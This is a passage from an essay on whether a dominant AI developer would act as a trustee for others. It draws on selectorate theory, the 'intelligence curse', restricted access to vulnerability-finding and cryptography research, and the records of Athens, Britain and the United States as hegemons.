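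An AI developer's winning coalition today might consist of the researchers it cannot replace, the shareholders who control its board, the firms that supply its chips and data centres, and its home government. Under the theory, the developer would give the researchers high salaries, the shareholders returns, and the government early access or secret briefings. Everyone else would get only what those groups also wanted for themselves.

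If the government answers to voters, its place in the coalition gives them some indirect influence over the developer, but it does nothing for people in other countries. The coalition would shrink as AI took over the research, because the developer would no longer have to worry about staff resigning in protest.

### What a developer can withhold

A developer's temptation to extract also depends on whether it can shut others out of each product it makes. Conybeare and Gowa debated a similar question about free trade, which was whether a hegemon could exclude other countries from it.

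| Product | Can the developer keep people from using it? | Does one person's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Published mathematical proof | No | No |
| Published safety research | No | No |
| Repair to widely used software | Hardly, once it is out | No |
| Access to a model | Yes | Somewhat, because it runs on a limited number of chips |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes |

The proof and the safety research are public goods only because somebody published them. The developer can withhold an unpublished discovery as easily as it can withhold the model, so it decides which of its discoveries become public goods, but it cannot take one back after publishing it.

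Giving away proofs also costs a developer much less than giving away use of its model. Publishing a proof costs almost nothing once the AI has found it, and brings prestige, while free use of the model occupies chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. A developer may therefore publish many proofs and still charge as much as it can for its model, so customers could infer little about next year's price from its generosity with proofs.

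Security flaws are harder to classify. Describing a flaw helps others avoid the same mistake, but until engineers have repaired it, the description also shows attackers how to break in. A developer that wants to benefit everyone may therefore have a good reason to tell only a few people first, but one that wants to favour its friends can give the same reason.

### When nobody needs people's work

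The stationary bandit leaves the farmers half of their harvest because it needs them to go on farming. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that AI could remove this reason. They took the name from the "resource curse", the theory that governments which live on oil money tend to neglect their citizens because they need neither their taxes nor their skills. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

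1. Employers replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper, beginning with junior staff.
2. A growing part of all income goes to those who own the AI and the chips, and governments come to depend on taxing them instead of taxing wages.
3. Schools, hospitals and fair courts no longer do much for the income of the powerful, who lose interest in paying for them.
4. People who can no longer threaten to strike, emigrate or stop paying tax have little left to bargain with.

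McGuire and Olson's model gives a similar result when machines produce the income, because their output does not fall when their owner takes more. If income stays at 100 whatever the tax rate, the ruler does best by taking 100% and funding every project that adds more to income than it costs. It would build power stations efficiently, but it would not build a school for people whose work nobody needs, because the school would add nothing to income.

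Economists and political scientists disagree about the comparison with oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing oil income had not generally made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that it had, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has spent heavily on its citizens since. Its example suggests that the effect of oil money depends heavily on who holds power when it arrives. Drago and Laine accept this, and want countries to strengthen their democratic institutions before AI replaces most work.

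Another reply, drawn from selectorate theory, is that people do not need to be useful as workers as long as a leader needs their support. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies look after them because they vote. But an election result takes effect only if soldiers, police officers and civil servants act on it. A ruler whose army and government offices ran on AI could ignore the result at much less risk.

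One can also answer that generosity would cost the owners very little. If AI raised output a hundredfold, they could match everyone's present income with 1% of that output, and even a slightly kind owner might do so. This makes mass poverty less likely, but it doesn't restore people's bargaining power, because they would be living on an allowance that the owners could stop.

Finally, people may remain necessary for longer than the argument assumes. If AI did 90% of a job and only a person could do the rest, that person's work might become more valuable. In Epoch AI's tests, today's models could not replace an employee. The intelligence curse depends on AI replacing nearly all valuable work, or at least the work of the people who can check rulers by refusing to obey.

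### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic had to decide who should benefit from a model unusually good at finding software flaws. On 7 April it announced that it would not release the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

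Eleven other organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

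The argument for this restriction is good. An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw the same day, while a repair may take weeks to write, test and install. If everyone had received the model on 7 April, attackers would probably have moved faster than defenders. Limited access can also benefit people who don't have it, because when one partner repairs the Linux kernel, everybody who installs the update is safer. In June Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

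That month Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as water, power and healthcare. But it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The programme had reached about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic had chosen the participants by its own criteria, and outsiders could not always find out which ones it had chosen. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of organisations in India had been admitted but that their names were not disclosed.

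Selectorate theory gives reason to be suspicious of the choice of invited companies, because they include Amazon, on which Anthropic depends, and several other large and powerful companies. A developer might have chosen them to secure its coalition's loyalty, or simply to protect the most widely used software, much of which they make.

The results are also difficult to judge, because finding a flaw protects the public only after someone repairs the software, and the data on repairs are incomplete. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reported Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws found by partners between April and July, more than 33,000 of them high-risk or critical. The figure comes from a survey of some partners, fewer than half of whom said how many flaws they had repaired. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security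 company VulnCheck, examined separate figures on flaws that Anthropic itself had reported. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public list and only 202 were marked as fixed, though the list probably omitted some repairs.

Garrity also found that attackers had used just 2 of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or its partners. The restriction may have kept attackers from learning about the flaws, or most of the flaws may not have been worth exploiting. VulnCheck's figures slightly support the second explanation, because attackers used flaws found by AI about as often as they used other flaws.

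The partners depended on decisions they did not control. When the US government's order led Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5 in June, defenders lost access along with everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted one warning that a blunt restriction could "hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams".

Anthropic widened access again in October. Regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws can now apply for the lowest of three tiers. The top tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government. OpenAI had adopted a similar policy a month earlier. It said it would at first limit its Astra model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI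 gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

So the restriction loosened over six months, roughly as a developer acting in good faith would have wanted. However, Anthropic still decided who got access. In April it had suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term, but in October a rejected hospital would still have had to ask Anthropic to reconsider.

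### The withheld findings in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps messages and payments private on the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or name the affected algorithms.

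Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks, one on a proposed digital signature system and one on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected a system in use. The company seems to publish an attack only when nobody relies on the system attacked. That is a sensible rule, because any damage from publishing too early would be permanent.

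The companies could also warn people without explaining the weaknesses. The remedy is to move to "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. A bank in Lagos can begin that move without knowing what is wrong with its present system. Both companies said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Mallory Knodel, in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

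Waiting also caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) described an "information vacuum" that people filled with rumours, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin's price plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quoted a US official assuring people that nobody needed to hoard food. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat. They may well be right, but ordinary users and most independent cryptographers had no way to check.

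The government also had a part in the companies' decision. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that they had been talking to the administration since the summer and that it had asked them to pause the work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which led the government's response, protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes. An American might see its involvement as a check on the companies, but a Brazilian whose messages depend on the same mathematics has less reason for comfort, because the agency knows about the weakness and may want to use it.

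Secrecy may not last long in any case. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third probably could too. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued that nobody could assume such discoveries would stay within a few laboratories or one country. Shafi Goldwasser, who won computing's highest prize for work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution about disclosing dangerous results but opposes slowing the research. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing new ones.

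The companies used Goldwasser's argument to defend their own research. In the same statement, they announced stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The aim is reasonable, since a model that helps a professor find a weakness would also help a criminal. But under these safeguards, the developers can do research with their models that their customers cannot, and they also decide when the rest of the world learns the results.

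On 8 December, after Anthropic had announced new restrictions for all its customers, the academic cryptographer Paul Grubbs argued against such restrictions in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026). He accepted that the safety concerns were legitimate but expected large companies to negotiate exceptions that universities and small firms would not get. That is a guess, though selectorate theory would lead one to expect the same. Engineers replacing vulnerable systems may need the same models to test the replacements. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards might block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography, and estimated that they would affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. But very few people do this research, so that fraction could include much of their work.

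## What Athens, Britain and the United States did with dominance

AI companies have been making decisions on this scale for only a few months, too short a time to show how a dominant actor treats others over the long run. Athens, Britain and the United States are the usual examples of states that dominated others for decades, and historians know a good deal about what each supplied to other states, what it took from them and who could object.

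### Athens and the Delian League

In 480 and 479 BC an alliance of Greek cities defeated a Persian invasion. Nobody knew whether the Persians would return, and many cities on the Aegean islands and coasts were too small to defend themselves. Sparta had led the alliance, but the allies hated its commander and asked Athens to take over. In 478 they formed what historians call the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where it kept its treasury and held its meetings.

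The Athenian historian Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that Athens decided which allies would provide ships and which would pay money. The allies were independent at first and made decisions in common councils. In return for their contributions, they got a fleet that none of them could have afforded alone. In about 466 BC, 200 ships under an Athenian general destroyed a large Persian fleet at the River Eurymedon, in what is now southern Turkey.

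Athens used force against allies that tried to leave the league. The island of Naxos tried within about ten years of joining, and Athens besieged it until it gave in. Thucydides calls it the first allied city that Athens subjugated in breach of the agreement. Thasos, a richer island, withdrew in 465 after a quarrel over mines and trading posts, and held out for more than two years. Athens then made the Thasians pull down their walls, hand over their fleet and give up the mines.

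The allies had made this easier for Athens. Many disliked serving far from home and chose to pay instead of sending ships. Lambert (2017) explains in *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire* that Athens spent the money on its own navy, so allies that later revolted were short of resources and military experience. By 431 only Chios and Lesbos still sent ships. A company could weaken itself in the same way by replacing its engineers with a developer's cheaper model. It would save money every year but find the developer's terms increasingly hard to refuse.

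In 454 BC Athens moved the Delian League's treasury from Delos to its own acropolis. The economist Brad DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, dates the end of Athens's true hegemony to this move and calls what followed embezzlement. Fighting with Persia, the league's original purpose, stopped in about 450, but the allies still had to pay. Athens gave a sixtieth of each payment to the goddess Athena, recorded these gifts on a stone nearly four metres high, and began to build the Parthenon.

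The biographer Plutarch, writing about five centuries later, reported that opponents of the Athenian leader Pericles accused him of decorating the city with the allies' money. In Plutarch's account, Pericles replied that Athens owed the allies no explanation of how it spent the money as long as it kept the Persians away. A builder paid a fixed price could give that answer, but a trustee must account for how it spends the money even if it achieves what the money was for.

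Historians disagree about how much Athens collected. Thucydides gives 460 talents a year at the start and 600 by 431. A talent was about 26 kilograms of silver, enough to pay a warship's crew for a month or two. Athens gave a sixtieth of the money to Athena, and multiplying those gifts by 60 suggests lower totals, perhaps 200 to 250 talents in 478 and at most about 390 in 431.

Unz (1985), in *The Surplus of the Athenian Phoros*, defended Thucydides by comparing the league's income with its spending and reserves. The league's campaigns up to 450 probably cost at least 10,000 talents, and Athens still had about 5,000 in reserve. An average income of 510 talents a year would have totalled nearly 14,800 over 29 years, roughly enough for both. An income of 300 to 350 a year would have totalled about 10,000 at most, leaving nothing to save. The calculation is sensible, but several of the campaign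 costs are guesses.

Athens raised the Delian League's tribute most steeply in 425 BC, during its war with Sparta. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League* translates the order, under which heralds summoned envoys from the cities and a board of ten set the new amounts. Thasos's tribute doubled from 30 talents to 60.

By then an ally with a complaint could plead in Athens or revolt. Mytilene, the main city of Lesbos, revolted in 428. When it surrendered, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men and enslave the women and children. The next day Diodotus argued for mercy, telling the citizens to consider their own interests and leave justice aside. They narrowly reversed the decision, and a ship carrying the new order arrived just in time to prevent the massacre. Athens still executed the leaders of the revolt, more than a thousand people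 according to Thucydides, and divided most of the island's farmland among its own citizens, who collected rent from the farmers.

Athens promised its allies better terms after it had lost its power. Sparta won the war in 404 BC and dissolved the empire. When Athens founded a second league in the 370s, it promised to collect no tribute, gave the allies a council of their own and barred Athenians from owning land in allied territory. The cities remembered the first league and were free to stay out of the new one. Athens was soon collecting payments under another name, and several of the strongest allies went to war with it and left the league in the 350s.

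### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

British ships carried about half of the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years Britain tried to stop everyone else's. It negotiated treaties, bribed governments, stationed warships off West Africa and sometimes used force.

The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, consider Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain 1.78% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in total, most of them to disease. For comparison, Norway, the most generous donor in their figures, gave 1% of its income in development aid between 1975 and 1996.

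However, the naval, legal and diplomatic effort accounts for only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest is money that Britons stopped making or paid in higher prices:

| Cost to Britain | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Lost slave trading, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Dearer sugar | 0.24% |
| Lost sugar shipping | 0.23% |
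| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |

These entries add up to 1.95%, which differs from the published total by the amount of the entry for exports to West Africa, so that entry may overlap with another. A larger problem is that the total includes income Britons lost by ceasing to wrong others, which is not a gift to them. The estimate is good evidence of how much Britons were willing to lose for a moral cause, but much weaker evidence of how much they gave to others.

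The patrols themselves achieved fairly little. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on patrol at the peak around 1850. The navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* puts the number freed at nearly 200,000, out of 3.2 million people taken from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. On either figure, the navy freed roughly one in twenty of those taken.

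Pressure on the buyers worked better. In 1845 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850, after a short conflict with Britain, Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80% of the slave trade, counting pressure like this.

France and the United States suspected that the patrols were an excuse to control the seas, and France was strong enough to make Britain suspend a search agreement in 1845. Brazil also objected but was too weak to make Britain back down. But its objection carried little moral weight, because its government did not represent the enslaved people in the ships' holds. Those people also had no say in what happened to them after their rescue. The navy landed many of them in British colonies such as Sierra Leone, where some had to work as apprentices for years.

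Britain kept up the campaign mainly because of domestic politics. The campaign's strongest supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the established Church, who made up about 21% of the electorate after the reform of 1832. Elections were often close, so governments found it safer to pursue slavers than to offend these voters. Kaufmann and Pape think the Dissenters wanted above all to cleanse England of sin, and saw slavery as part of the same corruption as aristocratic rule. When other countries refused to help, some Britons became more determined, because the campaign had become a matter of national pride. Gwee and Tan also found that principle explained Parliament's votes on ending the patrols better than material interest did.

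### British trade, gold and colonies

Free trade and the fight against slavery sometimes conflicted. Until 1846 Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, where slavery had ended in the 1830s. This cost British consumers more than £5 million a year. Parliament then voted to equalise the duties, which made slave-grown sugar cheaper in Britain when it came from Cuba and Brazil, the two places the navy was trying to cut off from new slaves.

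In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept out foreign grain. In the traditional account, Britain then opened its market and led the world towards free trade. The economic historian John Nye challenged this in 1991 by dividing Britain's and France's customs revenue by the value of their imports. On this measure, Britain's average tariff was higher than that of supposedly protectionist France for most of the nineteenth century.

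Douglas Irwin, a historian of trade policy, replied that Britain collected most of this money on goods it hardly produced, such as tea, tobacco and wine. Suppose one country taxes all imports at 15%, while another taxes tea and wine at 80% and nothing else. The second may have the higher average tariff, yet foreign makers of cloth or steel can sell there freely. Nye answered that making wine expensive protected British brewers and distillers. Both have a point, since Britain's market was open to many foreign producers but much less so to French winegrowers.

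The timing also fits hegemonic stability theory poorly. DeLong thinks Britain was a hegemon only after 1870, but it had already repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 and signed a trade treaty with France in 1860. Germany raised its tariffs in 1879 and France in 1892, when, by the theory, British leadership should have kept markets open.

Britain is also famous for managing the gold standard, under which each currency was worth a fixed weight of gold. John Maynard Keynes compared the Bank of England to the conductor of an orchestra. Barry Eichengreen's research showed that other countries sometimes had to rescue it. When the London bank Barings nearly failed in 1890 because of its Argentine business, the Bank of England borrowed £3 million in gold from the Bank of France and obtained another £1.5 million from Russia. The French helped again in 1906 and 1907. The economist Marc Flandreau later argued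 that central banks gave such help irregularly, when it suited them. Even so, these episodes look more like the small group of households sharing the cost of a street lamp than the hotel buying it alone.

Britain's treatment of its colonies depended heavily on whether they could resist. In 1859 Canada raised its tariffs on manufactured goods, including British ones. Sheffield manufacturers complained to London. Canada's finance minister, Alexander Galt, insisted that Canadians had the right to decide their own taxes, and Britain let the tariff stand.

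India, which the British government had taken over from the East India Company in 1858, could not give that answer. In 1896 it had a 3.5% duty on imported cotton cloth, and London made it charge the same rate on cloth from Indian mills so that Lancashire manufacturers would not be at a disadvantage. Indian taxpayers also paid for much of an army that Britain used from China to Africa.

Many Britons gained little from the empire. Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback concluded in 1986 that British taxpayers paid much of the cost of defending the late Victorian empire, while a fairly small group of investors collected the profits. An empire can therefore exploit its colonies without making its own population much richer.

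### The Marshall Plan and the dollar

Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion, mostly as grants, or about 5% of one year's American output. The recipients had some say in how the aid was divided, because they set up a joint organisation that proposed the division. Congress also protected American interests by requiring that at least half of the goods travel in American ships.

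DeLong and Eichengreen argued in 1991 that Marshall Plan aid was too small to have rebuilt Europe by paying for factories and railways. They thought it did more through its conditions, which pushed governments to control inflation, free prices and trade with one another. The United States could also withhold the money. When the Netherlands attacked the Indonesian republic in December 1948, it suspended aid to the Dutch East Indies, and the threat of losing the rest of their aid helped persuade the Dutch to accept Indonesian independence.

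In *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), the political scientist Stephen Walt, like Stone and colleagues, attributes American generosity to the Soviet threat. The same threat made American leaders much less generous elsewhere. The United States helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, partly because it feared communist influence there.

The United States also supplied the money in which most countries trade and save. Foreigners who hold dollars and American government bonds are lending to the United States, usually at low interest. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, then France's finance minister, called this an "exorbitant privilege" in the 1960s.

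Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Hélène Rey estimated in 2007 that between 1952 and 2004 Americans earned about 2.1 percentage points a year more on their investments abroad than foreigners earned on theirs in the United States. If a country's foreign assets and debts each equal its annual output, a gap of that size brings in about 2% of output every year. Stephanie Curcuru, Tomas Dvorak and Francis Warnock objected in 2008 that much of the apparent gap came from inconsistent data.

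Some of the extra income may also be a fair payment for insurance. In later work with Nicolas Govillot, Gourinchas and Rey found that the United States transferred wealth equal to 19% of its annual output to the rest of the world during the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Americans owned many foreign shares, which collapsed, while foreigners owned American government bonds, which kept their value. Like the United States, an insurer collects more than it pays out in a normal year. Only the part of the extra income that exceeds a reasonable premium is rent, and nobody knows how large that part is.

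Foreigners have no vote on how the United States manages the dollar. In 1971 President Nixon, without consulting other governments, stopped exchanging their dollars for gold. His treasury secretary, John Connally, told European officials that the dollar was "our currency, but it's your problem".

### Who could borrow dollars in a crisis

In 2008 many foreign banks that had borrowed dollars for short periods suddenly could not renew the loans. The European Central Bank could create euros to help them, but not dollars. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, therefore opened "swap lines" to 14 foreign central banks. Each could exchange its own currency for dollars and later reverse the exchange at the same rate, paying interest. By December 2008 these central banks had borrowed more than $580 billion. The swap lines performed the third of Kindleberger's tasks, lending cash in a panic,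 and the Federal Reserve lost no money on them.

It also decided who could borrow. Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore received lines of $30 billion each. Iceland, whose banks were about to collapse, asked for one but did not get it, and had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund, which set conditions. Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha found that the best predictor of which emerging economies received a line was how much American banks had at stake there. One would expect this of a lender with an encompassing interest.

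In October 2025 the US Treasury, which unlike the Federal Reserve answers directly to the president, opened a $20 billion swap line for Argentina. Walt points out that Argentina is not an important trading partner of the United States, but its president, Javier Milei, openly admires Donald Trump. If Walt is right about the motive, loyalty had replaced financial exposure as the test for getting a swap line, and a country that failed either test had nowhere to appeal.

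### Walt's predatory hegemon

Walt thinks that under Trump the United States has become a "predatory hegemon", a dominant power that tries to gain more than the other side from every deal, with allies as well as rivals.

A predatory hegemon goes beyond ordinary selfishness because it will accept a smaller gain to get ahead of others. Suppose one trade deal would make the United States $10 billion richer and its partner $20 billion richer, while another would make the United States $2 billion richer and its partner $5 billion poorer. Olson's stationary bandit would take the first deal because it brings in more money, while a predatory hegemon would prefer the second because it gains relative to its partner. An encompassing interest therefore restrains a ruler who wants to be rich, but not one who mainly wants to be richer than everyone else.

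Walt's evidence comes mostly from 2025. The United States put a 40% tariff on Brazil in a failed attempt to win a pardon for its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. European leaders accepted a one-sided trade deal, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine. Japan and South Korea promised investments in return for lower tariffs. When the UN's shipping agency was about to approve a charge on ships' emissions, the United States threatened countries that supported the charge, and the agency postponed the vote for a year.

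Some people did change American policy. China, which refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, got a pause in the trade war. Trump lifted some of the tariffs on Brazil after they contributed to higher food prices for American shoppers.

Walt expects the strategy to fail in the long run because weaker countries will find other partners. Canada wants to double its non-US exports within ten years, and the European Union has signed new trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and South America. The threat to withdraw military protection will also become less effective, because allies will stop believing it if Washington never carries it out, and Washington will lose that leverage if it does.

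This argument is persuasive when China imports nearly as much as the United States does, but less so if an AI developer's customers have no alternative. Walt also concedes that predation may work for a time, and a developer with a fast-growing lead might not need it to work for long.

### Miran's bill for public goods

Stephen Miran, then chairman of Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, thought other countries had been exploiting the United States. Miran (2025), in *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*, argued that Americans supply two global public goods, military security and the dollar, and pay too much for both. Taxpayers fund the armed forces. Foreign demand for dollars makes the currency expensive, so American factories struggle to compete, and manufacturing employment has fallen by more than a third from its peak. Miran suggested that other countries could contribute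 by accepting American tariffs without retaliating, opening their markets, buying more American weapons, building factories in the United States or writing cheques to the Treasury.

Asking others to contribute can be reasonable, as in the street-lamp example, but working out the bill is difficult.

Miran admitted only in passing that demand for dollars keeps American borrowing cheap. Khazanah Research Institute's *Trump wants world to subsidise US empire* objects that he overlooked the exorbitant privilege. Phenomenal World (2025) notes that Miran also sees the dollar's central role as a source of American power, because it makes sanctions and export controls more effective. Conversable Economist's *Does the US Benefit When the US Dollar Is the Global Reserve* (2025) expresses surprise at the claim that the dollar's role is a burden, and cites Trump's threat of 100% tariffs on countries that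 stop using the dollar. Such a threat would be unusual if the role were a burden to the United States.

Miran also said that tariff revenue would help pay for American tax cuts and reduce the deficit, which would make it hard for a foreign taxpayer to see what her contribution had bought. She also may not be the one paying. Miran believes that exporting countries bear most of the cost of tariffs, while Walt says that Americans do. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein studied the 2018 tariffs and found that nearly all of the cost fell on American importers and consumers.

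Even if the bill were correct, it would still be unclear who may set it. In his speech, Miran doesn't total the costs or the benefits, or offer a vote on either to the countries that would pay. A dominant developer could similarly argue that repairing software for free entitles it to high prices or light regulation.

### What made hegemons behave well

The cases only partly support the common explanation for a hegemon's good behaviour, which is that it had a strong rival and needed to keep its allies.

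| Relationship | Main rival | Did the hegemon need its partner's willing help? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens and its allies, 478 BC | Persia | Yes, for ships and money | Common councils |
| Athens and its allies, 425 BC | Sparta | No, it could collect money by force | Much higher tribute |
| Britain and Canada, 1859 | France | Yes, to keep the colony loyal | Canada set its own tariff |
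| Britain and India, 1896 | France and Russia | Less, since it controlled the government | London set the tax |
| United States and Western Europe, 1948 | Soviet Union | Yes, as allies | Grants and a say in dividing them |
| United States and European Union, 2025 | China | Less than Europe needed American help | One-sided trade deal |

Every case in the table had a rival, so a rival alone cannot explain the differences. War with Sparta made Athens harsher toward its allies, because it needed their money and could stop them from leaving. A rival helps the weak mainly when they can change sides or refuse to cooperate.

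Dependence on willing partners explains these cases better. Athens needed its allies' crews at first, but it could do without their goodwill once they had paid for its fleet. This is discouraging if AI removes the need for most people's work, as Drago and Laine fear. The main exception is Britain's campaign against the slave trade, on which it spent money and lives even though the people on the slave ships had nothing it needed.

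That campaign shows how much domestic politics can achieve, but voters do not reliably protect outsiders. Athens was a democracy, and its poorer citizens had good reason to support the empire, which gave many of them land or paid work in the fleet. Its assembly condemned the Mytileneans one day and spared most of them the next. Indians who objected to Britain's tax on their cloth had no vote there, unlike the people in Britain who cared about slavery. A developer's staff or its home country's voters might likewise force it to act well abroad, but only if they cared about the people affected.

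Institutions have the weakest record against a determined hegemon. The council at Delos did not stop Athens from attacking Naxos or taking the treasury. The United States has kept the World Trade Organization's appeals court disabled since 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges. Existing rules can also obstruct a good cause. Kaufmann and Pape note that the freedom of the seas protected slave ships, which could often escape a British search by changing flags. Britain had to negotiate new rules treaty by treaty, and *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the result as one of the first international treaty regimes, backed by military force if necessary.

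Institutions may restrain a dominant power more when they give weak members practical leverage. The second Athenian league tried to do this by giving its allies a separate council. It is harder to say whether a dominant power can bind itself irrevocably, and that question belongs with the discussion of the conditions for legitimate power.

### Why these cases are weak evidence about AI

Three hegemons are too few to separate four possible causes. They are also famous for how they behaved, so a list that began with Soviet rule over Eastern Europe would have given a darker picture. Kaufmann and Pape chose the campaign against the slave trade because it was the most extreme example they could find, and they know of no other case that clearly meets their definition of costly moral action. The cases are also not fully independent, since the Americans who planned the world economy after 1945 were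 trying not to repeat the 1930s.

All three hegemons were also states. They had citizens to satisfy and territory to defend, and they changed slowly enough for others to respond. Athens, for example, moved the Delian League's treasury 24 years after founding the league. A company can act faster, but its own government can arrest its directors, whereas allies such as Naxos had no higher authority that could arrest Athenian leaders on their behalf.

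None of the three was close to a singleton. Sparta defeated Athens, and Britain needed French gold. The nearest case is probably the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to take over the world, but it had only a handful of bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. American restraint in those years is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if no one could retaliate.

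## What it means to be a trustee

A trustee owes duties to particular people, and someone can enforce those duties. Lawyers have used the word mainly for people who look after other people's property, and political theorists mainly for elected politicians. American restraint during the nuclear monopoly did not make the United States anyone's trustee, because it had made no enforceable promise to hold back.

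### Burke's trustee and Cruger's delegate

A trustee uses their own judgement to serve the people they represent, while a delegate follows those people's instructions. Henry Cruger and Edmund Burke disagreed about which one a member of Parliament should be when Bristol elected them both in 1774. Cruger said constituents should be able to give their member binding instructions. Burke argued in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a representative should give voters' wishes great weight and put their interests before his own, but that he also owed them his judgement: "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

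Burke gave two reasons why voters' instructions should not bind members of Parliament. First, members heard evidence and arguments that voters 300 miles away did not, so binding instructions would settle a question before members had discussed it. Second, Parliament served the whole nation, so if Bristol wanted something that would harm the rest of the country, its member should oppose it. Burke acted on this in 1778, when he supported freer trade for Ireland although Bristol's merchants feared the competition.

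As Bristol's MP, Burke was free to ignore his voters' opinions for six years, but by the election of 1780 he had annoyed so many of them that he could not win, and he withdrew. His patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat elsewhere, so he went on voting on laws that applied in Bristol. A firm that stopped buying from a dominant developer would be in a similar position to Bristol's voters, because the developer's decisions would still affect it.

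Burke later considered trustees whom the people concerned had not chosen. In a 1792 letter about Irish Catholics, who could not vote, he wrote that someone who shared a group's interests and feelings could represent it "virtually", sometimes better than an elected member would. But he doubted that this could last without some basis in real elections. An AI developer shares some interests with everyone, such as not being killed by its own AI, but not others, such as a translator's interest in keeping her job.

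The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that neither side of this dispute could be entirely right, because someone who only carries out orders is a tool, and someone who regularly acts against people's wishes has stopped representing them. She thought a representative may sometimes go against those wishes but then owes the people a good explanation. She also pointed out that a trustee in the legal sense need not consult or obey the beneficiaries, so a ruler could be a trustee without representing anybody.

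Rehfeld (2009), in *Representation Rethought*, found three separate choices inside the contrast between trustee and delegate. A representative can aim at the good of everyone or of one group, rely on its own judgement or on someone else's, and respond more or less to the prospect of reward or punishment. These choices combine in eight ways, so many representatives are neither Burke's trustee nor Cruger's delegate. For example:

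| Representative | Whose good? | Whose judgement? | Does the prospect of punishment change its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke at Bristol | The nation's | His own | Very little |
| A delegate of the kind Cruger favoured | Bristol's | The voters' | A great deal |
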